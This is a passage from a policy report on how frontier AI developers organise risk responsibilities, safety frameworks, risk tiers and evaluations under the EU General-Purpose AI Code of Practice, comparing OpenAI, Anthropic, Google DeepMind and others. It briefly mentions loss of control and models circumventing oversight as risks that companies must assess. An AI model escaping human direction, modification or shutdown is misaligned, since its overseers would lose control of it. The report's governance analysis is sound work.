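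The charge that the Code creates legal uncertainty has some basis, even though the Commission promotes it as a source of certainty. A company that does not sign has to follow only the Act, while a signatory also makes detailed public promises, with no guarantee that keeping them will count as compliance. If a signatory breaks a promise that goes further than the Act, it may not have broken the law, but it has still failed to do something officials have said they will monitor.

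This is an advantage, but probably a small one. The European Commission expects a company that has not signed the Code to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. It also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

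## Who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk and for compliance?

Article 55 doesn't specify how a company should divide up its work. For signatories, Commitment 8 adds three measures, on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. None of them mentions compliance staff, so each company has to decide where in its organization to put the people who deal with the AI Office.

### The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1

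Measure 8.1 of the Code, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, names four responsibilities and describes posts that would suit each. Its term "management body" means the organ that runs a company under national law. This body has an executive function, which is to set strategy and manage the company from day to day, and a supervisory function, which is to oversee the executives' decisions. At a typical American company, the senior executives have the executive function and the board of directors has the supervisory one.

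| Responsibility | What it involves | Post or body that fits | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A risk or audit committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Belongs to the supervisory side, not to the executives |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | Head of Research or Head of Product, who delegates to operational managers | None: the owner also runs the work that creates the risk |
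| Risk support and monitoring | Supporting and checking the process, which includes conducting risk assessments | Chief Risk Officer, or a vice president for the framework | Must not also run research, product development or other core business that may create systemic risk |
| Risk assurance | Assuring the board, or another independent body, that the process is adequate | Chief Audit Executive or Head of Internal Audit, with outside auditors as appropriate | Reports to the supervisory side |

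The Code requires a signatory to define the four responsibilities clearly and divide them across the company in a way that suits its structure. A signatory that makes the appointments in the table, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. A company with a different arrangement could still comply, but it would have to justify its choice. Smaller companies may use a lighter version, in which one board member oversees the risks and the board itself periodically reviews the process.

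It makes sense for the head of research to own the risk, because that person decides what to train and how long to test it, and so can reduce the risk. A safety team without control over those decisions would get the blame for choices it couldn't make. But few people have stronger reasons than the head of research to want a model released. To address this conflict of interest, the Code has a different executive monitor the process and conduct the assessments.

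That executive's independence is limited because the Code doesn't give them a veto over releases or specify whom they report to. A chief risk officer could report to a chief executive who badly wants the release, and the company would still benefit from the presumption. The board committee is supposed to correct for this, but if it meets only a few times a year, it will hear about most disputes only when someone reports them.

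Assurance can be weak too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that the Code puts no direct obligations on outside assurance providers. The company has to arrange for someone to assess its risk management and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Internal auditors have developed methods for this kind of checking since the 1930s, but an auditor trained in banking may be able to confirm that a biology evaluation took place and not be able to judge its quality. A frontier developer would have to hire auditors with technical training or lend its auditors experts who had no part in the evaluation.

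### How the Commission's report interprets the commitment

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, deals only with Commitment 8. The EU's publications catalogue lists the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, which includes the AI Office, and no individual author. The report covers how to interpret the commitment and what providers should prioritise when implementing it. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification.

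According to the report, Measure 8.1 requires providers to define and allocate all four responsibilities, and Measure 1.1 requires them to describe that allocation in their Safety and Security Frameworks. The report bases this interpretation on the usual methods of EU law, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a rule should have a practical effect).

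Suppose a company names a chief risk officer who has no staff and never sees evaluation results. This appointment would probably fall short of the commitment, even though the company has "defined" a responsibility in the ordinary sense of the word. Measure 8.2 calls for resources and access to information, and the purpose of the commitment is to manage risk, which an officer can't do without being able to affect decisions. Proportionality could allow a small provider's risk officer to hold a second job, as long as that job isn't running research.

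The report also compares the three measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries, and bases its recommendations on this comparison and the legal analysis. It gives implementation priorities for every measure, but a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1. A company can therefore check its appointments item by item, but the advice on resources and culture is more general.

The report is framed as the answer to a research question, and its recommendations aren't binding. Its best claim to legal weight comes from the chapter's recitals in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which call for signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. A research report probably doesn't count as such guidance, even one from the AI Office's own department. A signatory doesn't break the Code merely by departing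 from the checklist, but it should expect officials to ask why and would be wise to record its reasons in advance.

The report came out more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began, when companies had already made most of their appointments. Until then, they had to rely on the Code itself and on unofficial examples such as the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The sample covers responsibilities, resources and culture, but METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. Companies can use the Commission's checklist at their next framework assessment, which the Code requires at least every 12 months.

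### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. Computing power matters because evaluations need the same chips the company uses to train models and serve customers. If a risk team asks for two weeks on a large cluster and gets three days, it may miss an ability that takes many attempts to bring out. Information matters just as much, because an evaluator who sees only the finished product, with its safeguards switched on, can't tell what the model could do if someone removed them.

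The Code requires resources "appropriate" for the risks but sets no minimum budget or headcount, so a company can easily claim to have provided enough. A record of every test that the risk team asked for and didn't get, with the name of the person who refused it, would be better evidence.

Measure 8.3 asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risk take a balanced approach to it. It gives examples of what this looks like:

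- leaders explain the framework clearly to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- the people who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports;
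- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year;
- the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These indicators are only examples, so a signatory doesn't have to show all of them. Some are hard to interpret. If nobody has used an internal channel for a year, the company may have had no problems, or its staff may not trust the channel. The survey can help to show which explanation is right. The Code treats active use of the channel as a good sign, which seems right for a company that builds several new models a year.

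The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad performance reviews and a hostile working environment. It adds to the protections in the EU's whistleblower directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act extends to infringements of the Act. Many people who test frontier models work in the United States, where they may find it hard to rely on European employment protections. The experts who chaired the drafting thought the existing legal protections were limited and recommended a dedicated, anonymous channel to the AI Office. The Office has since opened a whistleblower tool.

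Companies differ in what they disclose about internal channels for reporting concerns. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy. It also promised a way to report that officer's own conduct to the board. Every internal channel needs such a route, because the person who receives complaints may be the subject of one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company learns of safety incidents, but describes no anonymous channel or protection from retaliation. OpenAI may have set these out in its employment policies.

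### What the companies disclose about their roles

The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) include an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk. Such criteria measure what a framework discloses, and a company may well have a risk officer its framework doesn't mention. The AI Office should know more than the public, because signatories must give it their full frameworks.

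OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that company's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework also go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, this committee receives regular reports on technical assessments of models and on monitoring after release.

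OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, describes a Safety Advisory Group below board level, made up of leaders from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board committee oversees those decisions. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness, a Chief Information Security Officer and a Chief Compliance Officer, all of whom can propose changes to it. It doesn't identify which executive is responsible for managing systemic risk and which one monitors it, or name the people who hold these posts, so readers can't tell whether any post is vacant.

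OpenAI describes outside audits of its information security, which could provide part of the assurance the Code calls for. These audits don't show whether its evaluations are sound, and the published summary of its framework includes no mention of an internal audit function. The full version, which the AI Office receives, may fill some of these gaps. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI's statement on how its work fits the Code, doesn't add the missing names.

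At Anthropic, the main post is the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), under the company's 2025 policy this officer and the chief executive reviewed capability test results and decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards. If they decided to release a model that needed them, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The policy also provided for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company was following the policy.

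In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. This fits the Code's model poorly, because the executive who monitors the risk must not be responsible for the research that creates it, and a chief science officer is probably responsible for some of that research. Anthropic may since have given the monitoring role to someone else, and it could also argue that its arrangement is adequate without the presumption.

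It is less clear who is responsible at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a Substack newsletter, reports that version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, adds a section on governance. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, the company can't deploy a model broadly until a designated internal body has approved the model's safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. The framework's February 2025 version named several councils that might review such questions, including an AGI Safety Council.

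Microsoft relies more on ordinary corporate governance. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment, and the process is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. When xAI published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, it intended to designate a risk owner for each major area of risk but didn't name any. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud in November 2025, so outsiders can't tell how those companies assign responsibility for risk.

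| Company | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Irish company's board; Foundation board's safety committee | Leadership decides; no named owner | Safety Advisory Group, probably; executive not identified | Outside security audits; no internal audit disclosed |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Board and Trust receive release decisions | Chief executive, probably | Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also chief science officer | Outside review about once a year; no internal audit disclosed |
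| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear | Internal body that approves safety cases, probably | Unclear |
| Microsoft (2025) | Board | Executive officers, probably | Not identified | Internal audit |
| xAI (2025) | Not identified | One owner planned per area of risk | Not identified | Not identified |

The entries marked "probably" are inferences, because these companies don't use the Code's four terms in the documents described here.

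The Code's scheme corresponds closely to the three lines model, with risk owners in the first line, support and monitoring staff in the second, and assurance staff in the third. Except for Microsoft, the developers in the table disclose little about a third line. The first two lines are also not clearly separated. OpenAI's advisory group is made up of company leaders, some of whom may run the work they assess, and Anthropic gave one person roles in both lines.

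A company can use its researchers' knowledge to assess risk without letting them make the final decision. There is still a reasonable case for letting them decide. Very few people understand frontier models well enough to judge their risks, and many of those people build the models. A strictly independent risk officer might know too little to challenge the head of research.

### Where the compliance staff sit

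Companies can put their EU compliance staff in the legal department, the safety team, or partly in each. To see how much this matters, suppose evaluators can't rule out that a new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help. That would put it in OpenAI's top tier for cyber offence. Suppose also that the developer's head of research thinks the tests overstate the danger and wants to release the model next week with the existing safeguards.

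If the legal department handles compliance, the evaluators send their results to lawyers, who draft the Model Report. The general counsel can object if the draft leaves out a test or departs from the company's framework, and the chief executive signs. The lawyers know what the AI Office will ask, but when the evaluators and the head of research disagree, they can't easily tell who is right. They may be tempted to settle the dispute through wording. For example, "We found no evidence that the model reached the top tier" can be literally true even if the evaluators concluded that they couldn't rule it out.

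If the safety team handles compliance, the people who ran the tests draft the report and the head of safety signs it, so the AI Office gets a description from people who understand the results. However, a compliance officer who works for the head of safety will find it awkward to report that the team skipped a test. And if the head of safety works for the head of research, the main objection to the evaluators' conclusion comes from someone two levels above them.

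In a split arrangement, the safety team writes the risk judgment, and the legal team checks it against the Code and sends it to the AI Office. Either team can object, and the chief executive signs after the board committee has seen both positions. This takes longer, and each team may assume that the other has checked an important detail. It still seems the best of the three arrangements, as long as the legal team can't rewrite the safety team's conclusion and the head of compliance can go to the board without the chief executive's permission.

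OpenAI's published arrangement looks closest to the split one. Its legal function decides which updates to the Frontier Governance Framework the company needs and oversees them, while the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the judgment that a model's risks are acceptable. OpenAI also describes continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk staff follow the framework. In the dispute above, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership would decide. The evaluators would have a good argument, because OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. OpenAI doesn't disclose who drafts its Model Reports, or whether an evaluator who loses the argument can take it to the board.

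Anthropic also seems to separate the two kinds of work, at least on paper. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's frontier AI law and other regulatory requirements, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's voluntary safety policy. Anthropic says much of the framework grew out of practices it already followed under the voluntary policy, so the same people may run both. Under the 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive would have settled the dispute over the model, and the board would have learned of a decision to release it.

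At Google DeepMind, the internal governance body could apparently stop a model's release by refusing to approve the safety case. This is a stronger power than the right to make recommendations, although its value depends on who sits on the body. The public summaries don't show which department the EU compliance staff work in.

The Code lets the company decide who signs a Model Report, which counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. But under Measure 10.1 the company must keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. In this dispute, the record should include the evaluators' original conclusion, the head of research's objection, and the chief executive's reason for preferring one to the other. Without that record, officials investigating after an accident would find only the final wording.

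### The authorised representative

Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a GPAI model on the market. Mistral doesn't need one because it is a French company. Providers of open-source models are also exempt, unless the models pose systemic risk. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes the companies that provide models from those that fine-tune them, integrate them into products or deploy them. The requirement applies only to companies that count as providers.

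The representative can be a subsidiary, a law firm, or any other person or company in the EU that accepts the mandate. The mandate must empower it to:

- verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55;
- keep a copy of the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model's release;
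- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information it needs to establish compliance;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take on the model.

The AI Office may contact the representative in addition to or instead of the provider. The provider must enable the representative to do its job. To verify compliance with Article 55, a representative would in practice need the full framework, the current Model Report, the evaluation results behind it and the reports of any serious incidents. It would also need a named person at headquarters who can get answers from the research teams within days. The Act doesn't list these items, so the company should include them in the mandate.

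The representative must also end its mandate if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking its obligations, and it must immediately tell the AI Office why. A subsidiary would find this very difficult because it would be reporting its own parent company. An outside law firm would be freer to resign, but it would probably see less of what goes on inside the provider.

OpenAI probably doesn't need a representative for its systemic-risk models, because it names an Irish company as their provider. But that company depends on headquarters much as a representative would. Its directors oversee systemic risk in models that OpenAI presumably trains and tests mostly in the United States. Under the published framework, the directors are shown material changes to the framework itself. The framework doesn't mention a right to demand test results or delay a launch. Without such powers, the directors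 could have to answer to the Commission for a release they couldn't stop.

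## How does a company's own safety policy become the framework the Code requires?

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework the same year. Both companies wrote these policies voluntarily and could change them at will. When they signed the Code, they agreed to adopt a Safety and Security Framework with the contents prescribed by Commitment 1. A company can build this framework from its existing policy, but it will usually have to add risks, reasons and forecasts that the policy left out.

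### What the framework must contain

The framework gives a high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk across all its models. Under Measure 1.1, in the copy of the Code on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, it must also cover:

- the trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments, such as a set amount of training compute or a new group of users, and the reasons for choosing them;
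- the criteria for acceptable risk, including the systemic risk tiers, and the reasons for them;
- the safeguards the company would need at each tier;
- estimates of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far;
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model;
- who is responsible for systemic risk;
- how the company updates the framework and approves the changes.

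Some of what the Code requires was already common. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with required safeguards. The Code also requires a justification, so a signatory can't simply announce that it will add safeguards once a model can help novices make a weapon.

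### Deadlines and revisions

A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to an unredacted version.

Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 June. It must confirm the framework by 29 June, or by 22 June if it wants to release the model on 6 July. In the second case, the AI Office might see the framework only a week before the release. Most frontier developers should have much more time between notification and release, because they must notify the Commission as soon as they forecast that a model will cross the threshold. They therefore need a framework before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

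The company must keep the framework up to date and at least state of the art. Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog with an explanation of what changed and why. The company must also review the framework every year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework no longer works or that staff aren't following it. A near miss involving another developer's similar model, or a safeguard that attackers have learned to bypass, could be enough to require an early review.

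In the review, the company must consider whether the framework suits the models it expects to develop, sell and use over the next 12 months. It must also list any failures to follow the framework, explain why they happened, and plan how to fix whatever might cause further failures.

Anthropic (2026) includes a similar review of its voluntary policy in the policy's version history, reporting that it found several lapses in October 2024. It completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed tests. Avoiding rushed tests is a reasonable aim, but any company can end a breach by loosening the rule it broke. The changelog and the list of failures should help the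 AI Office notice when this happens.

### Tiers and safety margins

A signatory must look for any systemic risk that its model could pose, and it must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as helping someone make a weapon;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale;
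- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference.

The company must define tiers for each of these four risks. The tiers must describe what a model can do, and may also consider its propensities (how it tends to behave) and estimates of the risk. For any further risk the company identifies, it may use other criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

OpenAI, for example, defines three tiers of CBRN risk. At Tier 1, a model gives little more help than a search engine, or gives some help to experts. At Tier 2, it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. At Tier 3, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can complete the whole process of producing one without human intervention. Because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, OpenAI would have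 to add a fourth if a model reached Tier 3.

Tiers must also be measurable, which is difficult for the most worrying capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. One test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in AI. A company can try to measure that afterwards, but it needs the answer before it decides whether to use the model.

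The company must apply a safety margin when it compares a model with its criteria. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that might fail.

Suppose that under a company's framework, a model reaches a cyber tier when it succeeds in 50% of a set of simulated attacks. A new model succeeds in 42%, but better tools raised earlier models' scores by about 10 points after their release. If the company adds a 10-point margin to allow for similar gains, the new model's score becomes 52%, and the company should treat it as having reached the tier.

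The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, but its published framework doesn't quantify the margin either.

### The decision and the safeguards

Under Commitment 4, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If it is foreseeable that a risk will soon become unacceptable, the company must act before proceeding.

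The safeguards under Commitment 5 must suit the way the company distributes the model and withstand deliberate attacks. A company could filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or screen what users ask and what the model answers. It could also limit a powerful model to vetted users at first. Some of these measures are less effective when people can download the model's weights, because they may be able to train the refusals away, and a filter on the company's servers won't protect a copy that runs elsewhere.

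Commitment 6 covers theft and unauthorised access. The company must define a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop, including insiders. It must also implement the security measures listed in an appendix to the Code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The company can strengthen these protections in stages as the model becomes more capable.

Anthropic may have trouble meeting the Code's requirements on insider threats. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the attackers its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard was designed to stop. In version 3.4 of its safety policy, the company promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic could still meet the Code by protecting its models against less capable insiders, but it would have to explain why that was enough for a model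 that a foreign government might want to steal.

### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies compare

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and says the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations. The new document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework.

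Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It belongs to the policy's third generation, which began with version 3.0 in February.

| Part of the Code | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | Three tiers; safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons; none for radiological or nuclear ones |
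| Cyber offence | Three tiers | No threshold |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, largely exploratory | Thresholds for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research |
| Harmful manipulation | Included as a risk, but without tiers | No threshold |
| Forecasts of higher tiers | None in the public summary | None alongside the thresholds |
| Decision to proceed | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the company explains whether benefits justify the risks |

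Anthropic has in effect added a second document to cover what its voluntary policy leaves out. According to Anthropic, this Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, assesses all four compulsory risks, so the gaps in the right-hand column don't prove that the company is breaking the Code.

OpenAI's document fits the Code more closely because the company wrote it for this purpose, but its scope appears too narrow in one respect. It applies to externally deployed models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Commitment 4 covers the development and use of models as well as their release. An internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens would seem to fall under the Code but outside OpenAI's published process. The full framework OpenAI gives the AI Office may deal with such a case.

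OpenAI's statement of 31 July 2026 on how its work fits the Code fills few of these gaps. OpenAI presents the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework as a way to turn principles into practical decisions, and uses cybersecurity as its example. The company gives legitimate defenders access to advanced cyber models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and it has worked with European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The programme fits Commitment 5 well, since limiting access to vetted users is one of the Code's examples of a safeguard. But the statement doesn't compare OpenAI's practices with the Code measure by measure, and it doesn't mention manipulation. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, refers readers to the statement for more on the company's approach.

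### Harmful manipulation as a test case

Of the four compulsory risks, harmful manipulation best shows whether a company has changed its risk management or only its documents to meet the Code. Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports that critics complained OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The legal document now includes the section on manipulation that the Code requires.

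In its section on manipulation, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and gives no tiers. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this one. The Code requires both tiers and an estimate of probability and severity for manipulation. The AI Office sees a fuller version of the framework, but more detail alone wouldn't solve the problem if OpenAI has not yet developed a method for assessing manipulation.

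OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing before it. The argument has some merit, because the damage from an influence operation depends heavily on how many accounts spread the messages and whether anyone believes them, and a test of the model alone won't reveal either. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has started, and a company can test beforehand how persuasive a model is and whether it will write targeted propaganda when asked.

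Google DeepMind went further than OpenAI in September 2025 by adding a capability level for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, one of the policies that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares with the Code. This suggests that a developer can define such a level, though it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's is in the right place. OpenAI could publish a provisional tier for harmful manipulation and revise it, as it already does for loss of control.

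### Forecasting when models will reach higher tiers

For each risk that has tiers, the Code requires the company to estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The company must explain its assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is. The AI Office and signatories discussed these forecasts at a meeting in March 2026.

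A forecast is most useful when the company compares it with the time it needs to build safeguards. If stronger security takes nine months to build and a model will probably need it in six, the company has to start the work immediately and may have to delay the model. The forecast also gives the AI Office evidence of what the company could foresee, which matters because Commitment 4 requires the company to act before a risk becomes unacceptable.

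However, a company might not want to write down an early date, because it would then have to explain why its safeguards weren't ready. It could give a very wide range instead, which would be hard to criticise and of little use for planning. The AI Office could discourage this by comparing each forecast with what happened and asking the company to explain large errors.

Even an honest forecast may be poor. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Companies at least have a template, since METR's example framework includes a section on timelines to higher tiers.

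### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a company relax a safeguard because comparable models already create the risk. The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026. It emphasised that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Digital Magazin (2026) dates the AI Office's report on the meeting to 3 August and describes strict requirements for evidence and procedure. It also claims that companies must document which competitor's model they use for comparison. This requirement would be sensible, but it remains uncertain because CADE's summary doesn't mention it.

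The case for such clauses is that withholding a model does little good if anyone can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Similarly, the Code exempts a model from Commitment 6, which covers security, if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

This reasoning is much weaker for whole models and their safeguards. A second unsafe model gives attackers another option if the first developer fixes its safeguards, and it may reach people who never used the first. It also gives the next developer another unsafe model to compare its own with. If five companies each measure their risk against the riskiest model on the market, each can truthfully say it added little, even as the total risk grows.

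A fixed baseline can prevent a rival's 2026 release from making a new model look harmless by comparison. OpenAI's Tier 2 for CBRN risks measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

The Code also makes it hard to rely on a marginal-risk clause, because Commitment 4 requires a company to determine whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable and doesn't mention competitors. A company could try to include competitors in its acceptance criteria, but it would still have to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

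### Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a related change five months before the July meeting. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage from earlier versions.

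Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others with weaker safeguards continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast the field moved, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

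Critics object that Anthropic has replaced a clear promise with softer language. PC Gamer's article contrasts the old commitment to stop with phrases such as "responsible development" and "risk management". A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are moving fast, since that is when a company will be most tempted to continue. A promise the company can drop because competitors are moving fast gives outsiders little assurance.

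Anthropic has kept some restraints. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company must publish a report analyzing its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and its own efforts to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competition as a casual excuse, but they don't set a level of risk above which it would stop.

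Anthropic's argument about competition is also weaker in Europe than elsewhere. The company wants rules that bind its competitors too, and Article 55 applies to every provider that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The Code's other signatories have accepted the same decision rule as Anthropic. Coordination is incomplete because companies write their own criteria and Meta has not signed, but European companies and customers can no longer assume that Anthropic would pause alone.

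Anthropic has signed the whole Code, so it has also promised the Commission not to proceed with a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. This is still, in substance, a promise to pause, and its strength depends on the acceptance criteria in Anthropic's legal framework, not those in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### When the two documents differ

Suppose a rival releases a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks and has weak safeguards, and a signatory has a similar model ready. The signatory's voluntary policy allows a release if the board agrees that the additional risk is small, but its legal framework requires stronger safeguards for models at that risk tier. Under the Code, the company must follow its legal framework, so it has to add the safeguards or hold the model back even if the board approves a release under the voluntary policy.

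If the voluntary policy is stricter than the legal framework, a company that ignores the policy doesn't necessarily break the Code. But officials could reasonably ask why the company considered a safeguard necessary in one document and not in the other. Whether ignoring the policy breaks the Code also depends on how the documents refer to each other. OpenAI's legal framework refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment governance, so changing the appendix might in effect change the legal framework. A company should check for this before changing either document, because it must send framework updates to the AI Office within five business days.

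Anthropic's voluntary policy could conflict with the Code. Under the policy, the company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. It may still proceed if it thinks the benefits justify the risks. But in its Model Report for the same model, it must explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 of the Code doesn't mention benefits, so an argument that persuaded Anthropic's board might not satisfy the AI Office, which could also read the company's public description of the risks.

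A company has good reasons to keep its safety policy and its legal framework as separate documents. A short policy is easier for researchers to follow, and Anthropic had issued five versions of its policy in 2026 by early July. If that policy were also its legal framework, Anthropic would have to send each revision to the AI Office with an explanation. But when a risk appears only in the legal document, a compliance officer may maintain the paragraph about it while no evaluator studies the risk. A company can avoid this by giving each of the four risks a named technical lead with a budget for testing, whichever document the risk appears in.

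## How are model evaluations carried out and documented for the regulator?

Suppose a signatory plans to release a large new model, Alder, in September 2027 and expects it to be much better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. The technical leads for cyber offence and the other risks have to design tests based on that expectation and use the results to estimate the harm Alder could do. The company needs this estimate to decide whether to release Alder, and it must also explain its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report.

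### From a list of risks to an estimate

Under Commitment 2 of the Code (in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute), the company first lists the risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic, starting from the types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. It must consider what it knows about similar models, including past incidents, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. It then keeps the risks that meet the whole definition and adds the four compulsory risks.

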